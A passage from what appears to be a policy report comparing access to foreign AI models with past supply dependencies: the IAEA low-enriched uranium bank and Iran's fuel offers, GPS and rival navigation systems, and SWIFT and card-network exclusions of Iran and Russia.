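The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose usual supplier fails to deliver. Its board approved the plan in December 2010, and the reserve opened in Kazakhstan in December 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA says is typically enough to fill one large reactor once or refuel it three times. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and a private foundation gave $150 million, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. That covers the reserve's costs for 20 years, at an average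 of $7.5 million a year.

A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel from any other source. It must also be complying with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA does not ask buyers to give up the right to build their own enrichment plants.

These rules would have excluded both countries with the best-known complaints. The Tarapur dispute was about India's refusal to open all its sites to inspectors. In September 2026 the IAEA expressed concern about Iran's "continued noncompliance" with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bank protects a country in good standing from an unreliable supplier, but it does not protect a country whose own conduct is in dispute.

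Fuel from the bank also must leave a landlocked country. The IAEA arranged transit through Russia and China, according to the EEAS's *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational*. Nobody has tested the arrangement in an emergency. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that no country had requested fuel since the bank opened.

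### Offers to Iran in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the United States proposed a regional consortium to enrich uranium under IAEA and US monitoring. It wanted the plants outside Iran, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected dependence on foreign fuel and recalled a failed exchange from 2010. Turkey and Brazil had arranged for Iran to hand over 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in return for fuel enriched to 20 per cent. Khamenei said the Americans "broke their promise" to provide the fuel, Iran International reported. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

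The Americans offered more in February 2026. Their envoy, Steve Witkoff, said they had proposed to pay for Iran's fuel during a ten-year halt to enrichment, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. Lokmat Times reported that another official called the offer "free nuclear fuel forever". The White House added that it had offered to lift sanctions and invest in a joint civilian programme if Iran permanently dismantled its enrichment plants. In September, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Mike Waltz* (2026), the American ambassador to the United Nations spoke of an offer to *sell* Iran uranium. These accounts differ on the price and duration, and all come from the American side.

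Iran made a counter-proposal on 26 February, two days before war broke out. It would enrich uranium to as much as 20 per cent, but would not stockpile enriched uranium gas and would accept broad inspections. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* judged that the proposal was too loose to stop Iran from building a weapon, but that it showed some flexibility and was unlikely to be Iran's final position.

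The offer remained open after the war began. In September the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said America could supply Iran with nuclear fuel from abroad, according to Zerkalo.az's *США готовы поставлять Ирану ядерное топливо в обмен на отказ от обогащения* (2026). On 11 November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said Iran would not send "a single atom" of its existing enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

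American officials took the refusal of free fuel as a sign that Iran wanted to keep the option of a bomb. That view has some support, since before the 2025 strikes Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level a power reactor needs. But Iran began enriching to that level only after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States, the proposed supplier, had also just bombed Iran, which gave Iran an ordinary reason to distrust the supply.

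### Whether supply reduced the wish for enrichment

| Country | How supply went | What it did about enrichment | Did supply reduce the wish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Foreign fuel, after a 2009 agreement with the United States | Promised not to enrich | Perhaps a little, but it had no plant to give up |
| Belgium and Spain | Fuel from Eurodif, which they partly owned | Built no plants | Possibly |
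| India | Delayed, then switched to France | Sought access to the technology in 2010 | No sign of it |
| Iran | None from Eurodif; late but lasting at Bushehr | Built plants, at first in secret | No |

The Emirates probably never wanted enrichment very much, while Belgium and Spain accepted a fuel supply that worked. Iran says it learned from being refused fuel in the past that it should make its own. India also became wary of relying on Washington, although its ministers spoke mostly of finding another supplier or reusing spent fuel.

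Iran's explanation does not fit the dates. According to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran's secret nuclear work began in the late 1980s, before France refused to deliver in 1991. The refusal cannot have started the programme, though it may have strengthened the case for continuing it. Russia's later fuel deliveries did not end the programme.

Histories like these cannot show what effect supplying fuel had. A country that never wanted an enrichment plant looks the same afterwards as one that dropped the idea because it could buy fuel. Suppliers also make their best offers to the countries that worry them most. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 are determined to enrich and the other 90 have no interest. Suppliers make special offers to 8 of the determined countries and 10 of the others, and no offer changes anyone's mind. Of the 18 countries with offers, 8 build plants,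 or 44 per cent. Of the 82 without, 2 do, or about 2 per cent. The offers would seem to encourage enrichment even though they had no effect.

Sanctions, wars and changes of government coincided with the fuel offers, and nobody can know what Iran would have done if France had been a reliable supplier. The cases do show that a country can receive reactor fuel for years while pursuing a determined enrichment programme.

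### How far the comparison applies to AI

A reactor runs as well on bought fuel as on fuel enriched at home, just as a hospital can use a model without holding its weights. In both fields, the supplier's politics can change the terms. The US Congress rewrote the conditions for India's Tarapur plant 15 years into a 30-year agreement, and France tried to use the renewal to get India to sign a treaty. A Chinese ministry with a contract for an American model would face the same risk.

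China also looks more like Iran than like the Emirates. The Emirates gave up enrichment technology it did not have, whereas Iran would have to close part of an industry that employs more than 17,000 people, according to its atomic energy organisation in GPS Daily's *Uranium enrichment Why Iran refuses to step back*. China's AI developers make up a much larger industry, and they would be asked to slow down in exchange for access to an American model.

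Fuel, however, can be stockpiled. In October 1982, with American deliveries stalled, a member of India's parliament cited the prime minister's estimate that Tarapur had enough fuel to last until 1984. That gave India time to bargain and to bring in France. A ministry cannot store a model's answers to questions it has not yet thought of, and users of Fable 5 lost access the day it was withdrawn. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent is also much the same whoever sells it, and it doesn't become outdated when a competing supplier improves its product.

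A fuel supplier learns little about its customer beyond how much electricity the reactor can make, while an AI provider may see the customer's plans. A fuel supplier can also take back spent fuel, as Russia requires of Iran because the spent fuel contains plutonium, but no American company could make China return the AI's answers it had saved for training.

Inspectors can detect missing reactor fuel by counting it. Bushehr's first delivery consisted of 180 assemblies, 163 for the reactor and 17 spares. Counting requires access, however, and the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stock since June 2025. Inspectors could not detect the theft of an AI model's weights by counting, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

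## Satellite navigation: why free access to GPS did not stop rival systems

India and Iran could both cite undelivered reactor fuel. By contrast, the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation service, has always been free to use and has never had a general cut-off, yet Russia, the European Union, China and India have all spent heavily on their own systems.

### What the operator of GPS can withhold

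Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver on the ground notes how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. A signal from 20,000 kilometres up takes about 67 milliseconds, and a clock error of one millionth of a second would put the distance out by 300 metres. No phone has a clock that good, so the receiver treats its own clock error as one more unknown:

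measured distance to satellite i = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is how far the receiver's clock is ahead. The receiver needs signals from four satellites because there are four unknowns (x, y, z and b).

A GPS receiver picks up signals but sends none back, so the United States cannot tell who is using GPS or where they are, whereas an AI provider receives every request. But the United States could still give other users a worse service. Until 2000 it used Selective Availability, which degraded the civil signal so that calculated positions were off by up to 100 metres, and sometimes more, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). The degradation affected the whole world and could not be limited to one country.

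President Clinton switched off Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal, at midnight on 1 May 2000. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) promised civilians positions up to ten times more accurate. In September 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, so no later president could simply turn it back on. But the American armed forces kept a separate encrypted signal, which they shared only with approved allies. They also worked on ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region, as *Selective Availability*, an official American web page, explains. The obvious method is to jam the civil signal.

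### Four alternatives

| System | Decision to build | Service | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Russia) | 1976, by the Soviet government | Full in 1995, and again from 2011 | Over 300 billion roubles, then about $10 billion, budgeted for 2012 to 2020 |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | Regional in 2012, global in 2020 | About $10 billion, by press estimates |
| Galileo (EU) | Proposed in 1999, approved in 2002 | First services in 2016 | $14.2 billion, by a French audit |
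| NavIC (India) | 2006 | Seven satellites in orbit by 2016, four working in December 2026 | 14.2 billion rupees approved, more spent |

The Soviet Union began GLONASS as a military system before the United States had promised GPS to civilians, so the system's origin is weaker evidence about the effect of free access than Russia's later decision to rebuild it. By 2001 fewer than ten satellites were working, and Russia could have abandoned the system and used GPS. Instead, the government approved a ten-year recovery programme that August, a little over a year after the American signal had improved.

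China's first version of BeiDou, with satellites launched from 2000, required users to transmit a signal, which could reveal their position. In 2003 China also joined Galileo and pledged about €200 million. The Europeans did not give China a say in Galileo's security or access to its encrypted service, and China put its effort into a larger version of BeiDou that people could use without transmitting.

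Europe tried to share GPS before it built a competitor. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) set out the EU's requirements for a joint system: firm guarantees against disruption, a full role in control and a fair chance for European industry. The United States would cooperate on technical matters but would not share control, mainly for military reasons. Russia offered something close to a full partnership based on its GLONASS system. The Commission recommended an independent system that would work alongside GPS, at an estimated cost of €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion.

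The free American signal made Galileo hard to finance. The Commission conceded that Europe would need public money as long as GPS was free, and it considered a levy on receivers. It hoped private companies would share the cost, but talks with them collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid for the satellites. Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget, 13 years behind schedule* puts the original budget at $5 billion and cites the French Court of Auditors' later figure of $14.2 billion. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* gives a larger sum of about €18 billion, but this also covers Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme.

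India planned a smaller system to cover its own territory and about 1,500 kilometres around it. The government told Parliament that it had approved seven satellites in May 2006 and expected to finish in six or seven years. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Chapter 7 Department Of Space of Report No.2 of 2018* (2018) found that 12.8 billion rupees had been spent on a system that still was not operational. The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network* puts the cost at 32.6 billion rupees by 2014, a figure that probably includes items the auditor left out.

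NavIC has had trouble staying in service. Swiss atomic clocks failed in orbit, a replacement satellite was lost in 2017 when its heat shield did not come off, and another satellite failed in 2025. According to ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026), a further clock failure left only three working satellites, one fewer than needed to fix a position. A new satellite restored the service on 3 December 2026 (IANS, *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position*, 2026). Meanwhile, India's armed forces were relying on GPS and GLONASS.

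### Two stories about denial

Many accounts of BeiDou and NavIC begin with the United States cutting off GPS in a crisis. The evidence is weak in both cases.

The Chinese story comes from one unnamed retired officer. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, in the South China Morning Post, quotes him as saying that China fired three missiles near Taiwan in 1996, that the first hit its target, and that "we lost track of the second and the third". He blamed the loss on the United States denying access to GPS. The article's background is unreliable, since it attributes the 1996 crisis to a proposal for "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president did not make until 1999.

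The officer's account doesn't rule out an ordinary fault. Western export rules at the time required commercial GPS receivers to stop working above certain speeds and altitudes, which ballistic missiles exceed. If the Chinese had fitted such receivers, the receivers could have lost the signal without any US action. A wider shutdown would have disrupted ships and aircraft around Taiwan and been hard to hide. China had already approved BeiDou two years earlier, though the episode might have persuaded it to build the larger second version, which is what the officer claimed.

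During the 1999 Kargil War, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of Kashmir. According to the Chennai Centre for China Studies, an Indian think tank, India asked the United States for GPS data that would have helped it detect those troops, and the United States refused. ThePrint gives a similar account. But a GPS receiver calculates only its own position, so GPS data could not have shown where the troops were. If the United States did refuse a request, the request may have been for satellite photographs or for the more accurate military signal.

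Indian pilots used GPS during the war. Some flew night bombing missions with stopwatches and GPS receivers, and GPS-aided bombing from safer heights improved the air force's results, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012). This is strong evidence against a total denial of GPS access, but local interference or a refused request remains possible. Lele (2016), an Indian defence analyst, found no official public information about any denial, only a few media references. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* traces the claim to a newspaper article from 2014, 15 years after the war.

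Both governments could have feared being denied GPS even if it had never happened to them. The United States said publicly that it could block GPS in a war zone, and China in particular had to expect that it might be the target. The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 is much better documented than either account of GPS denial, so a government deciding whether to rely on an American model has stronger grounds for worry.

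### How Washington responded to Galileo

On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers about Galileo, Europe's planned satellite navigation system. Europe intended to broadcast an encrypted government service on frequencies that the Pentagon wanted for M-code, its new military signal. In a war, the United States might want to jam every signal an enemy could use while its own forces kept navigating. If the two signals overlapped, jamming Galileo would also disrupt M-code. Wolfowitz thought "acceptable solutions can be found", according to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001).

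In a note reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission said the letter gave the impression that the United States mainly wanted to protect its world monopoly on secure navigation. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported that General Richard Myers, the most senior American officer, replied that the objections concerned only security.

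The technical problem was real, though the Americans may also have had other motives. European transport ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, and the two sides signed an agreement settling the dispute on 26 June 2004. Europe moved its encrypted signal away from M-code, the American military signal, and both sides adopted a common basis for their open civil signals. Each could then jam the civil signals in a war zone without losing its own military signal.

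The agreement also protected trade. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*, each side promised to consult the other before effectively requiring anyone to use a particular civil system. According to Galileo GNSS's *Galileo GPS Agreement*, a reprint of the Commission's press release, Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner who signed the agreement, hoped Galileo would become the "world standard" for civil use. The United States had failed to persuade its allies not to build an alternative, but it did get them to change the part of it that threatened US forces.

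### What the builders were paying for

Better accuracy alone cannot explain why Europe built Galileo, because Europe also built EGNOS, a much cheaper system that improves GPS by broadcasting corrections to it. EGNOS entered service in 2009. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* puts the cost of making it operational at $765 million, about one-nineteenth of the audited cost of Galileo. But EGNOS is useless without the American signal. Most of the extra money spent on Galileo therefore went on independence and on building up a European industry.

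In 1999 the Commission expected a world market of €40 billion by 2005 and thought European companies would struggle to compete without equal access to the technology. It was less consistent about defence. In its 2002 note, it replied to Wolfowitz that the encrypted service would not be "military or even quasi-military", but it warned in an annex on strategy that Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years without Galileo. It also complained in the annex that an American company would sell a small decoding component only as part of a complete receiver, at 10 to 50 times the price.

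Military need is probably enough to explain why Russia and China built their own systems. Neither could let its weapons depend on a signal that the United States might jam in the war they were built for. India's motives are more mixed. The director of one of its space centres said that countries could deny service in a conflict as a form of "arm twisting", yet the government let NavIC, India's own system, run down to three satellites. ThePrint suggests that India's space agency had turned its attention to a crewed spacecraft and a space station. If so, prestige projects may have taken resources away from navigation.

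Prestige is hard to separate from the other motives, because a satellite system that serves an army also makes a country look modern. Chirac's remark about vassals could have been about status, security or both.

Most countries never built a navigation system, and free GPS may be one reason. Other reasons are that satellites are expensive and that most governments do not expect to fight the United States. Free GPS could therefore have satisfied nearly every country except those whose programmes the United States would most want to prevent. It may also have delayed Galileo by making private investors hard to find, but the French auditors blamed the project's rising cost on technical setbacks and poor management.

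### What remains of American control

An ordinary smartphone now uses GPS, GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou together. In the open it may receive 30 or more satellites, so it could lose all the American ones and still have plenty to work out its position. Each system has its own timescale, so a receiver that mixes them may need an extra satellite to calculate the difference, but this hardly matters when so many are available.

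Some dependence on GPS remains because older equipment, including clocks that synchronize telephone networks and power grids, may receive only GPS signals. The civil signals of the different systems also use similar frequencies, so one jammer can often block several of them. An army with its own encrypted signal is better protected than a civilian using four open signals. The United States can still disrupt navigation in a battle, but it can no longer put much pressure on Europe or China by threatening to switch GPS off.

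### Cost, lifespan and the moving frontier in AI

Galileo cost $14.2 billion, less than the $20 billion or more that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the computers behind the most expensive training run of 2028. The relative difference is greater per year of use. If Galileo lasts 20 years, it costs about $0.7 billion a year. A model that costs $6.6 billion to train and stays competitive for two years costs $3.3 billion a year, nearly five times as much. These figures exclude running costs.

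Chinese AI developers can recover some of their costs by selling their models, whereas Galileo had to compete with a free signal. Cheap American access would cut into those sales, but Beijing could respond with subsidies, much as European governments paid for Galileo when private companies would not.

Navigation equipment also stays useful for a long time. A satellite typically works for ten years or more, and an old GPS receiver can still find its position. A state with its own system must keep replacing satellites, as NavIC shows, but it can reuse designs it already has. In AI, a rival that wants to stay close to the frontier has to keep paying for new research and larger training runs.

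The largest difference from frontier AI is that most users of navigation reach a point where further improvement hardly helps. A lorry driver who knows the lorry's position to within a few metres gains little from knowing it to within one. GPS has kept improving, but BeiDou and Galileo only had to become good enough for most users. Once they did, China and Europe had little reason to care whether they could still use the American signal.

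A rival with a good AI model of its own may still want a better one, especially for finding software flaws before an attacker does. Access to an American model could therefore stay valuable to China even after it had built an alternative, whereas access to GPS largely lost its value once rivals had their own systems. But China would probably keep building its own models while using the American service, as Europe used GPS while it built Galileo. China would also be more exposed if it lost access than a phone is when it loses one of four satellite systems, because several weaker models may miss a flaw that the best one would find.

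## Payment networks: how scrutiny and exclusion produced alternatives

The United States has never switched GPS off for everyone, so countries that built rival navigation systems were preparing for a cutoff that had not happened. But Iran and Russia have both actually lost access to SWIFT, the main network for messages between banks, and Visa and Mastercard have left Russia. Russia had eight years' warning, and it coped far better at home than abroad.

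### What SWIFT and the card networks do

Banks own SWIFT jointly and run it from Belgium. It connects more than 11,000 financial institutions, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. SWIFT carries messages about payments but doesn't move the money (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 2022).

Suppose an Iranian factory owes a German company €1 million for a machine, and the factory's bank keeps a euro account at a bank in Frankfurt. The payment takes three steps:

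1. The Iranian bank deducts the value of €1 million from the factory's account.
2. It sends the Frankfurt bank a SWIFT message with instructions to pay the German company.
3. The Frankfurt bank takes €1 million out of the Iranian bank's account and credits the German company.

Only the payment instructions cross the border, so if SWIFT disconnects the Iranian bank, the bank still has its account in Frankfurt. But it has to send its instructions some other way, such as by fax, which is slower and easier to forge. Governments usually add sanctions that freeze the account or forbid the Frankfurt bank to deal with the Iranian one, and another messaging system cannot get around those sanctions.

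When a customer taps a card, the card network asks the customer's bank to approve the payment and passes the answer to the shop's bank. Later it adds up what each bank owes the others so that they can settle. If the network leaves a country, its cards stop working there unless another company takes over both jobs.

### American access to SWIFT's records

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records for tracing terrorists' money. SWIFT kept copies of its messages at a centre in the United States, so the Treasury could demand records of European payments too. The programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

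European officials were angry, but later reviews were fairly favorable to SWIFT. SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* notes that Belgium's data protection commission found in December 2008 that SWIFT had complied with Belgian law. Two months later, the European Commission confirmed that the Treasury had respected the agreed safeguards for personal data.

In January 2010 SWIFT started using a new system that kept messages between European banks in Europe, so the United States needed Europe's consent to get them. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement that February because it thought the privacy safeguards were too weak, but accepted a revised one, which came into force on 1 August. The revised agreement limits how and why the two sides share the data, and requires an EU official to be present when American investigators receive it. The European Commission (2010) argued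 for the agreement by saying that the programme had produced significant intelligence for European countries.

This long dispute changed where SWIFT stored its data and who could see it, but did not produce a rival network. The EU considered building its own system to search the records but dropped the idea in 2013. Banks kept using SWIFT because the banks they dealt with used it.

Moving the records helped because SWIFT is a Belgian company. An American AI provider could not protect a Chinese ministry's records by moving them abroad, because the CLOUD Act applies to data the company controls anywhere in the world.

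### Iran's two exclusions

In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned over Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's oil revenue and foreign trade fell, but the Atlanta Fed thought it difficult to say how much of this was due to the disconnection. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, which would have hurt Iran anyway. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal took effect.

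The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions that November. SWIFT then suspended Iranian banks again, even though the EU still supported the deal. This alarmed European governments more than the 2012 suspension, because American pressure had led a Belgian company to act against European policy.

France, Germany and Britain responded in January 2019 with INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without bank transfers into or out of the country. Suppose a French company sells Iran €1 million of medicine and an Italian company buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. The Italian company pays the French one, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine pays the pistachio grower, so both sellers get their money.

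INSTEX completed a single transaction, for medical supplies, in March 2020. Its owners closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing further deals. The method also had a basic weakness, because payments can cancel out only to the extent that imports and exports balance. If Europe sells Iran goods worth €100 million and buys goods worth €10 million, only €10 million can cancel out. Most of what Europe had bought from Iran was oil, and American sanctions had scared the buyers away.

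Many European companies also did far more business in the United States than in Iran. They feared American penalties, even for trade in food and medicine that American law allowed. INSTEX gave them a new way to pay but did not protect them from the US Treasury.

### Russia's eight years of preparation

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, some Western politicians wanted to cut Russia off from SWIFT. Their governments didn't, but Visa and Mastercard stopped serving a few Russian banks under American sanctions. Russia's central bank began building replacements for both SWIFT and the card networks.

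Russia's central bank built the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS) to carry messages between banks. Its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, later said it had done this when the threat of losing SWIFT first appeared, TASS reported. Russia also set up a company to handle card payments, the National Payment Card System (NSPK), in 2014. It issued the first cards under a new Russian brand, Mir, in December 2015, according to Interfax (2026).

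Mir spread largely because the state gave people little choice. The Bank of Russia's *National Payment System* lists pensioners, civil servants and people on benefits among those who receive the cards. Even so, Mir had 25.7 per cent of the market at the end of 2021, and Visa and Mastercard still dominated.

Russia's more useful preparation, which most customers could not see, was to require Visa and Mastercard to send their domestic payments through NSPK, a Russian company. So by 2022, NSPK was already processing payments made inside Russia on Visa and Mastercard cards.

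Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments agreed to bar some Russian banks from SWIFT. In March, Visa and Mastercard announced that they were leaving Russia. Their Russian cards stopped working abroad but have kept working inside Russia, because NSPK handles the payments. Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026) reports that the central bank now wants to phase out the cards because NSPK bears the cost of supporting them.

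### Success at home, partial success abroad

| Measure | Around the cut-off | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Russian retail spending without cash | 74% in 2021 | 88.4% in mid-2026 |
| Mir's share of the card market | 25.7% at the end of 2021 | Two-thirds of card transactions in 2024 |
| Foreign users of SPFS | 52, from 12 countries, in 2022 | 177, from 24 countries, at the end of 2024 |
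| SWIFT messages by Russian banks | About 157 million in 2021 | 18 million in 2024 |

Russians paid without cash more often every year after the cut-off. The latest cashless share comes from the Bank of Russia's *Payment trends in Russia* (2026), and Mir's share of transactions comes from the bank's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024* (2025). By April 2026 NSPK had issued 493.9 million Mir cards, more than three per person in Russia. Russians also made 18.3 billion payments in 2025 through the Faster Payments System (SBP), which the central bank launched in 2019 for payments by phone.

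SPFS has grown much more slowly outside Russia. It had 584 users in all at the end of 2024, according to TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial Messaging System*, and its traffic rose 23 per cent that year. But only 18 foreign institutions joined in 2024. A messaging network is worth joining only if the banks you want to reach have joined too. With n members, the number of possible pairs is

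n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

SPFS has 5 per cent as many members as SWIFT (584 against 11,000) but only 0.3 per cent as many possible pairs of members (about 170,000 against about 60 million). This exaggerates the gap, because most pairs of banks have no reason to deal with each other, but it shows why a bank in Brazil or Malaysia would gain little from joining SPFS.

Western governments have also made it risky for banks to join SPFS. In November 2024 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it would treat joining as a red flag and was ready to act more aggressively against those that did, according to Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025). In June 2024 the EU banned its own institutions outside Russia from using SPFS, and it extended the ban to Mir and SBP from January 2026 (Interfax, 2025). Earlier, in 2022, several Turkish banks accepted Mir cards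 from Russian tourists, then stopped after an American warning.

The figures for Russia's SWIFT messages come from Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has an obvious interest in showing that sanctions work. Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia without SWIFT* (2025) reported them. The 2021 figure is calculated from the service's statement that traffic fell by 55.5 per cent in 2022, to 70 million messages.

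Russian companies have nonetheless found ways to trade. According to the Bank of Russia's *Итоги работы Банка России за 2025 год* (2026), they settled about 85 per cent of foreign trade in roubles or the currencies of "friendly" countries in 2025. Roubles alone covered more than half of both exports and imports, whereas before the war companies had mostly used dollars and euros. These figures exclude deals that fell through because nobody could arrange payment. The central bank reported that cross-border payments improved in 2025 but acknowledged that businesses have difficulty settling with foreign partners. SPFS cannot solve this by itself because, like SWIFT, it works only between banks that already hold accounts for each other.

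### China's growing network

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) opened in 2015. Unlike SWIFT, it settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. The Chinese central bank had been planning it since 2012, before anyone threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, mainly to make the yuan easier to use abroad. The 2022 sanctions on Russia gave Beijing a second reason to expand it.

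CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan, or about $27.4 trillion, in the first ten months of 2026. That was more than in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg calculation. People's Daily Online counted 1,853 participants at the end of August. Only 211 of them connect directly. The others go through a direct participant, and many still use SWIFT messages to reach it.

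The yuan's share of payments on SWIFT has fallen since its peak of 4.7 per cent in July 2024, which may mean that traffic has moved elsewhere. Ding (2026), in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*, reports that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, put the yuan at 6 to 7 per cent of global payments, counting CIPS and transfers within banks, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in SWIFT's data. Pan has a reason to prefer the larger figure, but if it is roughly right, SWIFT's data now miss a large part of the yuan's use.

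### Europe's plans, and India's and Brazil's

Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments in the euro area, and many of its countries have no card network of their own. European banks launched a phone payment service called Wero in 2024, and in 2025 and 2026 they worked on linking it with national services such as Spain's Bizum. The European Central Bank is also preparing a digital euro, an electronic wallet that it would guarantee and banks would offer to their customers.

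Work on the digital euro began before Donald Trump returned to the White House. BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) reports that his tariffs on allies made it more urgent by raising fears that the United States might use Visa and Mastercard as a weapon. Banks had argued with the ECB over the plan for three years because they feared losing deposits and revenue. According to trend.at's *EU-Parlament für Verhandlungen über digitalen Euro bereit* (2026), a committee of the European Parliament approved draft rules in June 2026, and the full Parliament voted on 9 July to start negotiations.

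EU talks on rules for the digital euro ended in November without agreement. One open question was whether people under sanctions should have access, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026). Even a government that builds its own network to avoid being cut off from another must decide who can use it. The ECB plans a trial in the second half of 2027 with 36 payment companies and 19 national central banks (The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026)), so Europe will depend on the American networks for some years.

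India and Brazil have built successful payment systems, only partly out of fear of exclusion. India launched its Unified Payments Interface, UPI, in 2016, and by August 2025 people were using it for about 20 billion payments a month. Brazil's central bank launched Pix in 2020, and it handled more than 60 billion payments in 2024. Both governments mainly wanted cheap, instant payments for people and small shops that banks and card companies served poorly. Either system would also keep domestic payments going if Visa and Mastercard left. In July 2025 the US opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its electronic payment services, so even a system with domestic aims can provoke a US response.

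### Why the dollar has kept its place

Sceptics point out that none of these systems has displaced the dollar. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of nearly 90% of foreign exchange trades. It made up just under 60% of central banks' reserves that year, down from about 70% in 2001, but much of that lost share went to smaller currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars. CHIPS, the main private clearing house for large dollar payments, settles more than ten times as much as CIPS on an average day.

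Economists at the Richmond Fed argued in 2022 that SWIFT bans were unlikely to end the dollar's dominance. SWIFT carries messages about payments in any currency, so a bank that fears a ban gains little protection by switching from dollars to euros. China's limits on moving money in and out of the country also hold back the yuan. The yuan's share of payments is far below China's share of world output, which is about 19 per cent.

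To blunt the sanctions, Russia had to keep its shops open and pay for its imports, and it managed the first almost completely. The sceptics are right about the dollar, but Russia did not have to displace it. Similarly, a Chinese alternative to an American AI model could fail in the rest of the world and still keep China's hospitals running after a cut-off.

### What carries over to AI

Governments already restrict access to AI as a sanction. The EU package that banned Mir and SBP also blocked Russian access to some AI services, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025).

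Exclusion seems to work best against a country that hasn't prepared for it, and a threat gives the country time to prepare. The West threatened to exclude Russia in 2014 but didn't follow through then, which gave Russia eight years. Washington gave every foreign user of American AI a similar warning in June 2026, when it forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

Russia's handling of Visa and Mastercard also shows that a country can prepare to be cut off by foreign providers while still using them. A Chinese ministry could send all its requests through its own software. The software would normally pass them to an American model but could switch within hours to a Chinese model the ministry had already tested.

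AI services also lack much of the network effect that protects SWIFT. The United States could slow the growth of SPFS by deterring foreign banks from joining, but a domestic AI model is more like Mir, because a government can require its own ministries to use it without anyone else's consent. However, a Mir card works as well as a Visa card for everyday purchases in Russia, while a weaker AI model is a poor substitute for a stronger one in cyber defence.

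## Gulf data centres: access under security conditions

American companies already supply AI under security conditions in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which makes this a more direct example than the analogies of fuel, navigation signals and payment messages. The companies run American chips in data centres there and use them to serve some American models. Saudi Arabia has begun to build something similar. Both countries are American partners that have also done business with Chinese technology companies, so the deals show what the US government requires of a customer it does not fully trust.

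### From Microsoft's investment to Stargate UAE

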